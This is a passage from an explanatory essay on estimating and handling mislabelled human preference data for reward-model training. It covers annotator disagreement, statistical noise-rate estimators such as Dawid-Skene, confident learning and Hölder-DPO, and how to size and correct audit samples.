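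It's surprising that the wider cut helped so much more, since the extra labels it discarded were harder to judge and more often a matter of taste. Some may have been bad labels that a few reward models missed. But the scoring model may also have similar preferences to the committee's, so training on labels that match those preferences would raise the score whether or not the labels are right.

### What people disagree about

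A filter's precision depends on why people disagree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per dispute. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%.

Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, came up in 14% and 24% of disputes. Some annotators miss these errors and others don't mind them. The figures aren't shares of bad labels, because the taxonomy has no category for an annotator's slip. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They may be right, but this method will tend to miss slips, because someone who reads a pair afterwards can usually think of a reason for either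 choice.

Annotators can explain their own disputes more reliably. For *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a fact-checking note applied to a new social media post. They disagreed on 48 of 186 note-post pairs and then resolved each case by discussion. Thirteen of the disagreements (27%) came from reading errors, such as overlooking a keyword. Fourteen were about whether the post made a factual claim or expressed an opinion, and the other 21 involved ambiguity or interpretation. Discarding both labels in every dispute would have removed 96 labels, of which about 13 were misread.

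*Diverging Preferences* also tested whether strength of preference can predict where annotators will disagree. Each test compared a pair of responses that annotators strongly disagreed on with a pair they agreed on. The gap between an ordinary reward model's scores marked the disputed pair as more doubtful only 40–49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Reward models trained to predict the spread of annotators' opinions picked out the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

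Language models used as judges were no more hesitant about disputed pairs than about pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. A developer therefore can't substitute a single model's confidence for asking several people. A small gap might still indicate a wrong label, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Carelessness or a different view?

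Asking the same person twice, which can reveal slips, also helps to separate carelessness from real differences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a formula for this. For a given pair, let *D*(different) be the probability that two annotators give opposite labels, and *D*(same) the probability that one annotator gives opposite labels on two occasions. Then

*D*(different) − *D*(same) = τ / 2

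where τ measures how much annotators' lasting preferences differ. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way to the same degree, and 1 if half of them always choose A and the other half always choose B. Suppose different annotators disagree 30% of the time and the same annotator reverses 20% of the time. Two thirds of the disagreement is then inconsistency, and one third is lasting. (Lasting disagreement can still involve mistakes, if some annotators share a misconception.)

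An individual annotator's ratings can be very inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), looked for such inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

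Discarding the labels of the least consistent annotators can change what a model learns from the data, as well as how noisy the data is. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators gave scores that were 13 points lower on average, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Careless annotators may be too lenient, but the filter may also favour strict annotators, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

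*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was associated with more agreement between annotators, and long, looping paths through the text with less. It suggests that records of reading behaviour could help separate differing opinions from low confidence or poor work.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about who the annotators are. Its statistical model assumes that each group of annotators, such as an age group, has its own right answer to each item. An annotator gives the group's answer with probability θ and otherwise ignores the item and answers by habit or at random. Fitting the model to all the labels estimates θ for each annotator and each group's answer to each item. A dissenting label counts as noise if it comes from someone with a low θ, and as a real difference if reliable members of the same group tend to share it.

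In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them from a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of θ had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes a single right answer for everyone and so tends to treat dissent as carelessness. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behaved as it assumes. On real ratings, NUTMEG's labels helped classifiers predict how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

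NUTMEG also needs many labels per item when a group is small. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators and five people label each item, 59% of items have no label from that group. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of a group's answers when it made up 30% of the annotators, but a 10% group needed more than 15 labels per item, which preference datasets rarely have.

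### The perspectivist objection

Perspectivists object to treating disagreement as noise. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that filtering out items with low agreement wastes data and can make the trained model worse. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on the true, false or undetermined task, which found that disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings and that noise alone could not explain it.

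Discarding disputed labels also removes some annotators' views more than others'. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that majority voting always removes the minority's views. An annotator from an affected community may be outvoted because they know more about the subject than the others do. Fleisig and colleagues also cite Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations.

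A dispute filter alone can't distinguish a minority preference from a mistake. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer direct answers and 20% prefer answers that start with a question. Three random annotators label each pair, and the developer discards any label that the other two contradict. The minority's share of the labels falls from 20% to about 9%, so a chatbot trained on the rest will underrate what a fifth of people want. But if direct answers are simply right and the 20% are random mistakes, filtering the same labels cuts the noise rate from 20% to about 9%, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 64%.

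For questions with one right answer, this is a good reply to the objection. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for a question such as "What is the capital of Italy?", where people agree on the answer. If an annotator accepts the Sieve of Eratosthenes as a way to find a group generator, that label is wrong whatever the annotator's background. Something similar holds when a developer has deliberately chosen a standard, such as short answers, since the perspectivist's objection is then to the choice of standard rather than to the filter.

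The reply is weaker for tasks that only look factual. Fleisig and colleagues note that people disagree even about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". But keeping every disputed label would also keep plain mistakes. When annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' experiment reviewed their own explanations, they did not endorse 11% of them.

Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivists need a way to maintain quality without discarding disagreement. One option they mention is to mix in control items that no reasonable person would get wrong. A developer can then drop annotators who fail these items and keep the remaining disagreement on open questions. This should catch annotators who aren't paying attention, but it is a weaker test of judgement on hard cases. Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items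 still gave inconsistent ratings on other items.

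## Can the share of bad labels be estimated from the labels alone?

A developer can estimate the share of bad labels without rechecking any of them, but only by making assumptions about how the errors arise. Some methods compare several annotators' labels for the same pair, while others train a model and count the labels that don't fit its predictions. The developer can rarely tell from the labels whether the assumptions are true, and different plausible assumptions can give estimates of 9% or 27% from the same data.

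### One label per pair

Suppose each pair in a dataset has one label, and for pairs of a certain kind annotators pick response A 70% of the time. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of two different explanations that fit this figure. In the first, A is always the better response and annotators get it wrong 30% of the time, so the noise rate is 30%. In the second, A is better in 70% of these pairs, and annotators err 10% of the time when A is better and 23.3% of the time when B is. They would then pick A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 70% of cases, but the noise rate would be 14%. The noise rate could also be zero, if A is better in 70% of the pairs and annotators make no mistakes.

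Collecting more labels of this kind doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same 70%. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different data. With one label per pair and no further assumptions, the noise rate isn't identifiable.

Another assumption is that the developer has *anchor points*, examples whose right answer is certain. If A is certainly better in some pairs, the share of those pairs labelled B is the error rate. Liu and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, irreducibility, which roughly requires examples whose right answer is arbitrarily close to certain. But these conditions only work if the error rate is the same for every example with the same right answer. An annotator who never prefers gibberish to a sensible reply may still miss a subtle flaw in a proof, so the error rate on obvious pairs will usually be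 lower than the rate on the rest.

### Two annotators and an agreement rate

With two labels per pair, the developer can use the agreement rate. Suppose every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently, each at rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Solving for the error rate gives

*e* = ½ − ½√(2 × agreement − 1)

The InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which implies that 16% of their labels were wrong. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed 63% of the time, which implies that 25% of their labels were wrong, if both groups made errors at the same rate.

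This calculation counts all disagreement as error. If 10 of the 27 points of disagreement are instead label variation, errors account for only 17 points, and *e* falls to about 9%.

The errors may also be less independent than the formula assumes. The table shows how the implied noise rate changes while agreement stays at 73%:

| Assumption | Implied noise rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 27 points of disagreement are label variation | 9% |
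| Annotators err independently and equally often on every pair | 16% |
| 5% of pairs mislead everyone, and errors on the rest are independent | 21% |
| 54% of pairs are coin tosses, and nobody errs on the rest | 27% |

In the coin-toss case, the annotators disagree on half of the hard pairs, which accounts for all 27 points, and half of the labels on the hard pairs are wrong. Real data probably falls between this case and one where all pairs are equally difficult, since some comparisons are clearly harder than others. Pairs that mislead every annotator are worse for the developer because they raise both the agreement rate and the noise rate.

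Even without any assumption about independence, the agreement rate limits the possible share of wrong labels. If every pair has one right answer, each disagreement contains exactly one wrong label, so at least 13.5% of the labels are wrong. The annotators could also be wrong on every pair where they agree, which would raise the share to 86.5%. That upper limit is implausible, but the agreement rate alone doesn't rule it out.

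The discard decision depends on the share of *disputed* labels that are wrong, and label variation affects this share most. With two annotators and one right answer per pair, exactly half of the disputed labels are wrong, whatever the noise rate. If 10 of the 27 points of disagreement are label variation, the share falls to 31%, and if 12 are, it falls to 28%. The break-even rate in the earlier example was about 29%, so a small change in the amount of label variation, which is unmeasured, could reverse the decision.

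### Three annotators

A third annotator lets the developer drop the assumption that everyone errs equally often. Write *a* = 1 − 2*e* for each annotator, so that *a* is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who tosses coins. If annotators 1 and 2 err independently, and each is equally likely to err whichever response is better, then

2 × agreement − 1 = *a*₁ × *a*₂

and the same holds for the other two pairings. Three agreement rates then give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 81.5% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and 2 and 3 on 67.5%. The products are 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35, so *a*₁² = 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81. Annotator 1 therefore has *a* = 0.9 and an error rate of 5%. The other two come out at 15% and 25%. With only two annotators there would be one equation and two unknowns.

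The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the general version in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, with doctors' assessments of patients in mind. In their model, each item has a hidden right answer. Each annotator has a table of probabilities for recording each label given each right answer, so someone can be better at spotting A than at spotting B. Once the right answer is fixed, the annotators err independently. An algorithm fits the model by repeating two steps:

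1. Starting from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, it estimates each annotator's table by comparing their labels with the guess.
2. It recalculates the probability of each right answer for every item, giving more weight to annotators whose tables show few errors.

When the numbers stop changing, the developer has an estimated error rate for each annotator and can average over the labels to estimate the dataset's noise rate.

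Liu and colleagues proved a related result for noise that varies from item to item. Three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify that item's error rates, if the labels are informative, independent given the right answer, and all produced by the same error process. *InstanT* (2023) explains that labels are informative when the matrix of error probabilities has full rank. For a preference pair, this rules out labels that are equally likely to be A whichever response is better, such as those of an annotator who tosses a coin or always picks the response on the left. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) reaches a less optimistic result without this condition, but still assumes independence.

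The theorem describes what a developer could learn with unlimited data. Three labels on a single pair can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and neither split determines an error rate. In practice, the developer has to pool many similar pairs and assume they have the same error rate.

The result also holds only "up to label permutation". Annotators who are wrong 10% of the time produce exactly the same labels as annotators who are wrong 90% of the time on pairs with the opposite right answers, so the developer has to assume that annotators are right more often than not. That assumption is usually reasonable for a whole dataset, but it fails for some kinds of pairs, such as those where most people prefer a response with dead web links.

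The calculation also fails when annotators share errors. If 10% of the pairs mislead all three annotators, and their error rates on the rest are 5%, 15% and 25%, their true overall error rates are 14.5%, 23.5% and 32.5%. But the shared errors also raise their agreement rates to about 83%, 75% and 71%, from which the three equations give error rates of 5%, 13% and 22%. The estimated noise rate is 13%, while the true one is 23.5%. The equations fit perfectly with or without the shared errors, so the developer gets no warning. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a similar limit for items that carry several tags at once. Three noisy labels aren't enough to identify the error rates for one tag if the other two labels remain correlated once that tag's true value is known.

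### Borrowing labels from similar texts

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, calculate that collecting ten judgements for each label in Civil Comments, a set of about two million online comments, would cost roughly two million dollars. To avoid this cost, their algorithm finds the two most similar texts in the dataset for each text and treats the three labels as three judgements on one item. It counts how often pairs of these labels agree and how often all three agree, then solves for the error rates that would produce those counts.

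Their 11 datasets classify comments or conversations by whether they are harmful in some way, so a label applies to one text and doesn't compare two responses. The algorithm detected these shares of wrong labels:

| Dataset | Labels detected as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments (seven kinds of harm) | 2.2–5.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| PKU-BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

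The average was 6.2%. Human annotators hadn't fully verified these figures, but some of the detected errors are clear. In one, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replies that this can't be done legally, and the exchange is labeled unsafe.

The method's main assumption is that similar texts have the same correct label, and the same example shows how this could fail. Changing "cannot" to "can" in the reply would reverse the correct label but leave almost every word the same. If the algorithm treats the two texts as neighbours, it will flag a correct label as an error. It will also miss an error that annotators make consistently on one kind of text, because the neighbours share it. The assumption is even harder to defend for preference pairs, since two prompts on the same topic can easily have different winners.

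### Labels that a classifier contradicts

A developer with one label per item can also train a classifier on the noisy labels and check where its predictions disagree with them. *Learning with Confident Examples* (Northcutt, Wu and Chuang, 2017) uses these disagreements to estimate the noise rate, as part of a method called Rank Pruning.

Take an invented set of 1,000 comments, of which 500 are harmful. Annotators miss 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. This leaves 450 comments with the label "harmful" and 550 with the label "harmless", of which 150 are wrong in total. The method then works as follows:

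1. The classifier learns to predict the *recorded* label. At best, it gives each harmful comment an 80% chance of the label "harmful" and each harmless comment a 10% chance.
2. The developer averages these predictions over the comments labelled harmful, which gives 72%, and over those labelled harmless, which gives 23%.
3. Comments that score 72% or more count as confidently harmful, and those that score 23% or less count as confidently harmless.
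4. Of the 500 confidently harmful comments, 100 have the label "harmless", so the estimated error rate is 20%. Of the 500 confidently harmless ones, 50 have the label "harmful", which gives 10%.

Both estimates are exactly right. Rank Pruning then removes the estimated number of wrong labels, starting with those that fit the predictions worst, so the estimate sets the fraction to discard. Confident learning, which grew out of this work, extends the same counting to any number of classes.

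Northcutt and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the true share if the classifier's probabilities are perfect, no example is ambiguous between classes, and the chance of a labeling error depends only on the correct label. They write that, to their knowledge, perfect estimation is impossible without such a classifier. Preference data falls far short of these conditions, because many pairs are close in quality and annotators err more often on those.

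Hard examples can inflate the estimate even when every label is correct. Suppose all 1,000 comments now have the right label, but 100 of the 500 harmful ones are sarcastic, and the classifier can't distinguish them from harmless ones. It gives the 400 openly abusive comments a 100% chance of the label "harmful". The other 600 look alike to the classifier, so it gives each a 17% chance, because one in six of them is harmful. The average over the comments labelled harmless is also 17%, so all 600 count as confidently harmless. The method then treats the 100 correct labels on sarcastic comments as errors and reports a noise rate of 10%, when the true rate is zero. A developer who acted on this estimate would delete every example of sarcastic abuse from the training data.

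The estimate can also be far too low, because a classifier can learn the annotators' mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 labels on scanned documents, such as "letter" or "invoice". They found about 10.5% wrong, using their own category definitions because the original dataset had none. Yet the best reported model matches the recorded labels on 98.8% of the test documents. If the test labels are as noisy as the rest, the model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones. A developer who counted the model's disagreements with the labels would suspect at most 1.2% of the test labels. Some of the model's agreement with wrong labels may come from memorisation, since about 35% of the test documents have a near-duplicate in the training set.

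### Two clusters of training losses

A related method uses the training loss of each label, which is high when the label fits the model's predictions badly. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training wrong labels should have higher losses than correct ones. The developer plots the losses and fits two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for low losses and one for high:

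distribution of losses = (1 − π) × low-loss curve + π × high-loss curve

The fitted π, the share of labels in the high-loss group, is the estimated noise rate. The estimate is valid only if the wrong labels form the high-loss group and the correct labels form the other.

Preference pairs satisfy this only if the two responses clearly differ in quality. Suppose a reward model correctly scores one response 2 points higher. With the loss formula from the start, a correct label has a loss of 0.13 and a wrong one has a loss of 2.13, so they are easy to tell apart. If the gap is only 0.2 points, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, so whether the label is right makes little difference to the loss.

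Suppose 700 of 1,000 pairs are clear and 300 are close, and annotators mislabel 5% of the clear pairs and 20% of the close ones. That makes 35 + 60 = 95 bad labels, a noise rate of 9.5%. If the fitted curves put the close pairs in the high-loss group, the estimate is (300 + 35) / 1,000 = 33.5%. If they put the close pairs in the low-loss group, it is 35 / 1,000 = 3.5%. The estimate depends more on the shape of the curves than on the number of mistakes.

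Some cleaning methods don't estimate the share of bad labels at all. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of ways to clean preference data, includes a method that ranks pairs by how much higher a reward model scores the recorded winner than the loser. The paper tries treating the lowest-ranked 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% as wrong and reports whichever cutoff worked best. This is a reasonable way to tune a filter, but the best cutoff isn't an estimate of the share of bad labels. In the experiments by Zhang, Jing and colleagues described earlier, discarding 30% worked best when about 45% of the labels were probably wrong.

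### Hölder-DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO that estimates the fraction of mislabelled preference pairs without any clean data.

The method starts by reducing the influence of implausible labels. Let *p* be the model's probability for the recorded label. In Fujisawa and colleagues' analysis, Hölder-DPO multiplies a label's influence by *p*^γ, with γ normally set to 2. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, this cuts the weight of a wrong label from 0.88 to 0.88 × 0.12² ≈ 0.01, but the weight of a correct label only from 0.12 to 0.12 × 0.88² ≈ 0.09. As a wrong label becomes less plausible, its influence shrinks towards zero, and the model should end up close to one trained on clean data.

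After training, each label has a probability *p*, and the estimate is

noise rate = 1 − (average of *p*) × Σ*p*^γ / Σ*p*^(1+γ)

If the model separates the labels perfectly, *p* is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one. The two sums then cancel, the average of *p* is the share of correct labels, and the formula gives the exact noise rate. Fujisawa and colleagues assume something close to this, that a well-trained model gives flipped labels a negligible probability.

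When separation is imperfect, the estimate depends on how unevenly the probabilities are spread. If a model gives every label the same probability, the estimate is zero, even if the model has learned nothing and many of the labels are wrong. Hard pairs raise the estimate. For example, if no labels are wrong, but *p* is 0.95 for half of them and 0.55 for the other half because those pairs are close, the estimated noise rate with γ = 2 is 12%.

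The researchers tested the estimate by flipping a known share of labels. In one test, the training data was 10,000 pairs of film-review continuations, and a sentiment model decided which text in each pair was more positive. The estimates were accurate when up to 20% of the labels were wrong but levelled off at higher rates. With 40% flipped, the result depended heavily on γ (the recall figures follow from the other two columns):

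| γ | Estimated noise rate (true rate 40%) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

A developer using the default setting would discard 24% of the labels and leave almost half of the flipped ones in the data. Setting γ to 6 gives nearly the right estimate, but a developer couldn't know to choose 6 without already knowing the true rate. Training with γ = 2 still produced better models than the other versions of DPO in the comparison, so the training method can be useful even when its estimate is inaccurate.

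The second test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. The researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels, and the estimates were nearly perfect with both small language models they trained.

The share of bad labels was probably easier to estimate in both tests than it would be in real preference data. For the film reviews, the researchers first removed pairs with close sentiment scores, which would have inflated the estimate. In Golden HH, a model can perhaps recognise the right answer from GPT-4's style. Both tests also flipped labels at random, whereas real annotators make systematic mistakes that a model can learn.

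Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original HH-RLHF data, where the true rate is unknown, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspected labels improved the results of every training method they tried. But the two examples they print are questionable. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker in someone's belongings. Both responses help, and the annotator preferred the vaguer one. The researchers count this label as flipped because the other response is more helpful. An annotator judging harmlessness would have good reason to prefer the vaguer answer, so the label is bad only if the developer puts helpfulness first.

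### Similar estimates for one dataset

Several methods put the share of bad labels in HH-RLHF at about 25%. The agreement formula gives 25% from Anthropic's 63% agreement rate, and Hölder-DPO also gives 25%. Most of the reward models in Yeh and colleagues' committee contradicted 26% of the labels. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 15% for the Harmless data isn't comparable because it concerns labels on whole conversations.

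The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three calculations can count reasonable differences of opinion as errors. In Yeh and colleagues' follow-up, only about half of the labels that all eight models contradicted were plain mistakes, and the other contradicted labels were more often a matter of taste. If at most half of the contradicted labels are bad, they add no more than 13 percentage points to the noise rate. The rate could still be 25%, but only if about one in six of the labels that most of the models supported were also wrong, which the three similar figures can't show.

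A small set of clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct, would help settle the question because it provides information about the right answers that the noisy labels lack. A developer would usually get these by having experts recheck a sample. *CleanRM* (2026) uses such a set to estimate a separate error rate for each preference label. Its proof relies on matching each example to very similar clean ones, so it still needs assumptions.

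## How many labels must be rechecked to settle the question?

A developer can estimate the share of bad labels by having better-informed judges recheck a random sample, called an *audit sample*. A hundred rechecks are usually enough if the share is far from the break-even error rate. Near that rate, even thousands may not settle the question, but the choice of how many labels to discard then makes little difference. The judges' own mistakes can shift the estimate as much as sampling error can.

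### Drawing the sample

The developer rechecks separate random samples from the disputed group and the undisputed group, which also contains errors. The precision of the estimate depends on how many labels are checked, not on their share of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest rechecking a random 5% to estimate the noise rate. That would be 500 labels in a set of 10,000 but about 8,000 in HH-RLHF, which is far more than most decisions need.

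The auditors should judge each pair without seeing the recorded label, because people readily defend a choice presented to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet. Wu didn't test auditors, but an auditor who sees the recorded label may well defend it too.

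Before the audit starts, the developer also has to decide how to count pairs on which the auditors can't agree. For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people rechecked 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three model judges had labelled. The models had split on 50 of the pairs. The people reached a consensus on 19 of those 50 and contradicted the majority label on 8 of those 19. The error rate is therefore 42% if the developer counts only pairs with a consensus, but 16% if the other 31 labels count as acceptable. The developer would have reason to discard the disputed labels at the higher rate but to keep them at the lower one. The people also contradicted 7 of the 50 undisputed labels, on which all three models had agreed.

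### Thirty wrong out of a hundred

In the invented set of 10,000 labels, 3,000 are disputed and the break-even rate is 29%. Say the auditors recheck 100 disputed labels and find 30 wrong. A different hundred would give a different count, and the 95% *Wilson interval* measures this uncertainty. It contains every true rate *q* for which

|0.30 − *q*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / 100)

This gives a range of about 22% to 40%, which includes 29%, so the audit isn't enough to settle whether to discard or keep the disputed labels. Discarding them all loses 10% of the effective sample size if the true rate is 22%, and keeping them all loses 16% if it is 40%.

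Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way requires rechecking about 320 labels (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²). If 30% of those are wrong too, the new range of 25% to 35% still includes the break-even rate. Getting within one point would require rechecking about 2,200 of the 3,000 disputed labels. That is hardly worth the money, because the wrong choice is at most about 9% worse than the right one anywhere between 25% and 35%.

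Splitting the disputed labels into groups can help more than rechecking more of them. Suppose 50 of the 100 rechecked labels had a single dissenting judge and 7 of them were wrong, while most judges disagreed with the other 50 and 23 of those were wrong. The total is still 30 wrong labels, but the intervals for the two groups' error rates are 7–26% and 33–60%. The break-even rate for each group is 28–29%, so the same 100 rechecks now support keeping the first group and discarding the second. The developer has to choose the split before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough splits will find one that looks decisive by chance.

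A published audit shows how this works on real data. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 labels from each of four datasets, in which a label records whether a text is consistent with its source. A committee of four language models disputed some of the labels, and two experts rechecked those without seeing the original label or the models' answer. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

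| Dataset | Disputed labels | Wrong among them | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 (62%) | 49–73% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 28 | 13 (46%) | 30–64% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 (43%) | 31–55% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 (28%) | 16–44% |

The break-even rates would be 26–28% if every undisputed label were right. Small audits therefore settle the question for three datasets, though only narrowly for VitaminC, and leave it open for PAWS. But Nahum and colleagues assumed the undisputed labels were right without rechecking them, so they would have missed any error that the models shared with the original annotators.

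### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer who can afford 200 rechecks has to divide them between disputed and undisputed labels. The standard rule, *Neyman allocation*, gives each group a share proportional to

(number of labels in the group) × √(*e*(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the group's error rate. As *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) puts it, extra labels are useful where the outcomes vary. In the invented set, 4% of the 7,000 undisputed labels and 30% of the 3,000 disputed ones are wrong. The two products are almost equal, so the best split for estimating the overall noise rate is 100 and 100. If the auditors find 4 and 30 errors, the estimate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.8%, give or take 4 points. Simply dividing 34 by 200 would give 17%, because disputed labels make up half of the sample but only 30% of the dataset.

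The error rate among undisputed labels has little effect on the break-even rate, so the decision to discard depends much more on the disputed labels. The best split is therefore about 167 disputed labels and 33 undisputed ones. If the auditors find no errors in those 33, the true error rate among undisputed labels could still be as high as 10%, but that would raise the break-even rate only to 32%.

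Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. The usual solution is to estimate them with a small pilot audit. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) notes that a short pilot bases each group's share of the checks on unreliable estimates, while a long one uses up the budget. For example, if 4% of undisputed labels are wrong, a pilot sample of ten will contain no errors about two times in three, and the formula would then give that group no further checks. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as labels arrive and continuing to sample groups whose variability is still uncertain.

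A cheap model can do some of the checking if it is accurate enough. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), a cheap rater does not help once its mean squared error exceeds roughly the variance of the expert's verdicts. If 30% of labels are wrong, that variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A nearly free model that judges labels only as wrong or not wrong therefore helps only if it errs less than about 21% of the time.

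The developer can stop when the interval no longer includes the break-even rate, or when the largest possible loss is too small to justify more checking. In the example, going from 100 to 320 rechecks reduces the largest possible loss from 16% to 9%. Halving the interval's width again would take about 1,300 rechecks in total, or fewer with a correction for the limited number of disputed labels. Looking at the interval after every batch makes it less reliable. If the true rate is exactly break-even, the interval will exclude it in at least one of five evenly spaced looks about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single look. That mistake doesn't hurt the decision, since keeping and discarding are then equally good, but a developer who publishes the interval should mention the repeated looks.

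### When the auditors make mistakes

Auditors sometimes call a correct label wrong, and they sometimes accept a wrong one. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels that they call wrong, and *m* the miss rate, the share of wrong labels that they accept. If the true share of wrong labels is π, the auditors will report a share

*A* = π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*

and solving for π gives

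π = (*A* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. When auditors report that 30% of the disputed labels are wrong, the corrected share is:

| | No misses | 10% missed | 20% missed |
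|---|---|---|---|
| **No false alarms** | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| **5% false alarms** | 26% | 29% | 33% |
| **10% false alarms** | 22% | 25% | 29% |

These figures range from 22% to 38%, a spread almost as wide as the interval from 100 rechecks. Checking more labels narrows the interval but doesn't make the auditors more accurate. Correcting for their mistakes also magnifies sampling error, because the formula divides by 1 − *m* − *f*. With both rates at 10%, the 5-point margin from 320 rechecks grows to about 6 points.

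If the rates are unknown, the developer can estimate them on a *calibration set* of labels already known to be correct or wrong. These might be pairs that several experts settled by discussion, with some labels deliberately flipped. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Suppose the calibration set has 50 correct and 50 wrong labels, and the auditors misjudge 10% of each. After 320 rechecks, a corrected estimate of 25% has a margin of about 10 points, compared with 6 if the rates were known exactly. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the audited labels are correct. A calibration set of 75 correct and 25 wrong labels would therefore be slightly better.

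A very small calibration set can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its judge's error rates from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) drew 200,000 plausible combinations of the unknown rates and corrected the result for each. The measured difference could have been anywhere from −0.15 to +0.20, so the paper did not claim that a difference existed. It also notes that a larger calibration set would not fix a mismatch between that set and the data of interest. If the known labels are easier than the disputed ones, the auditors will look more accurate than they are.

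Without a calibration set, the developer can have two auditors judge the same pairs independently. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, the formula used earlier for annotators gives their error rate from how often they agree. Nahum and colleagues' experts agreed on 76% of the disputed items before discussing them, which implies that each was wrong 14% of the time. When auditors judge pairs blind, an error can produce either a false alarm or a miss, so both rates would be about 14%, and a reported share of 30% bad labels would correspond to a true share of 22%. The experts agreed on 93% after discussion, but the formula no longer applies because their judgments were no longer independent. The developer can instead work through a range of plausible error rates, as in the table. If the decision changes within that range, the audit hasn't settled the question.

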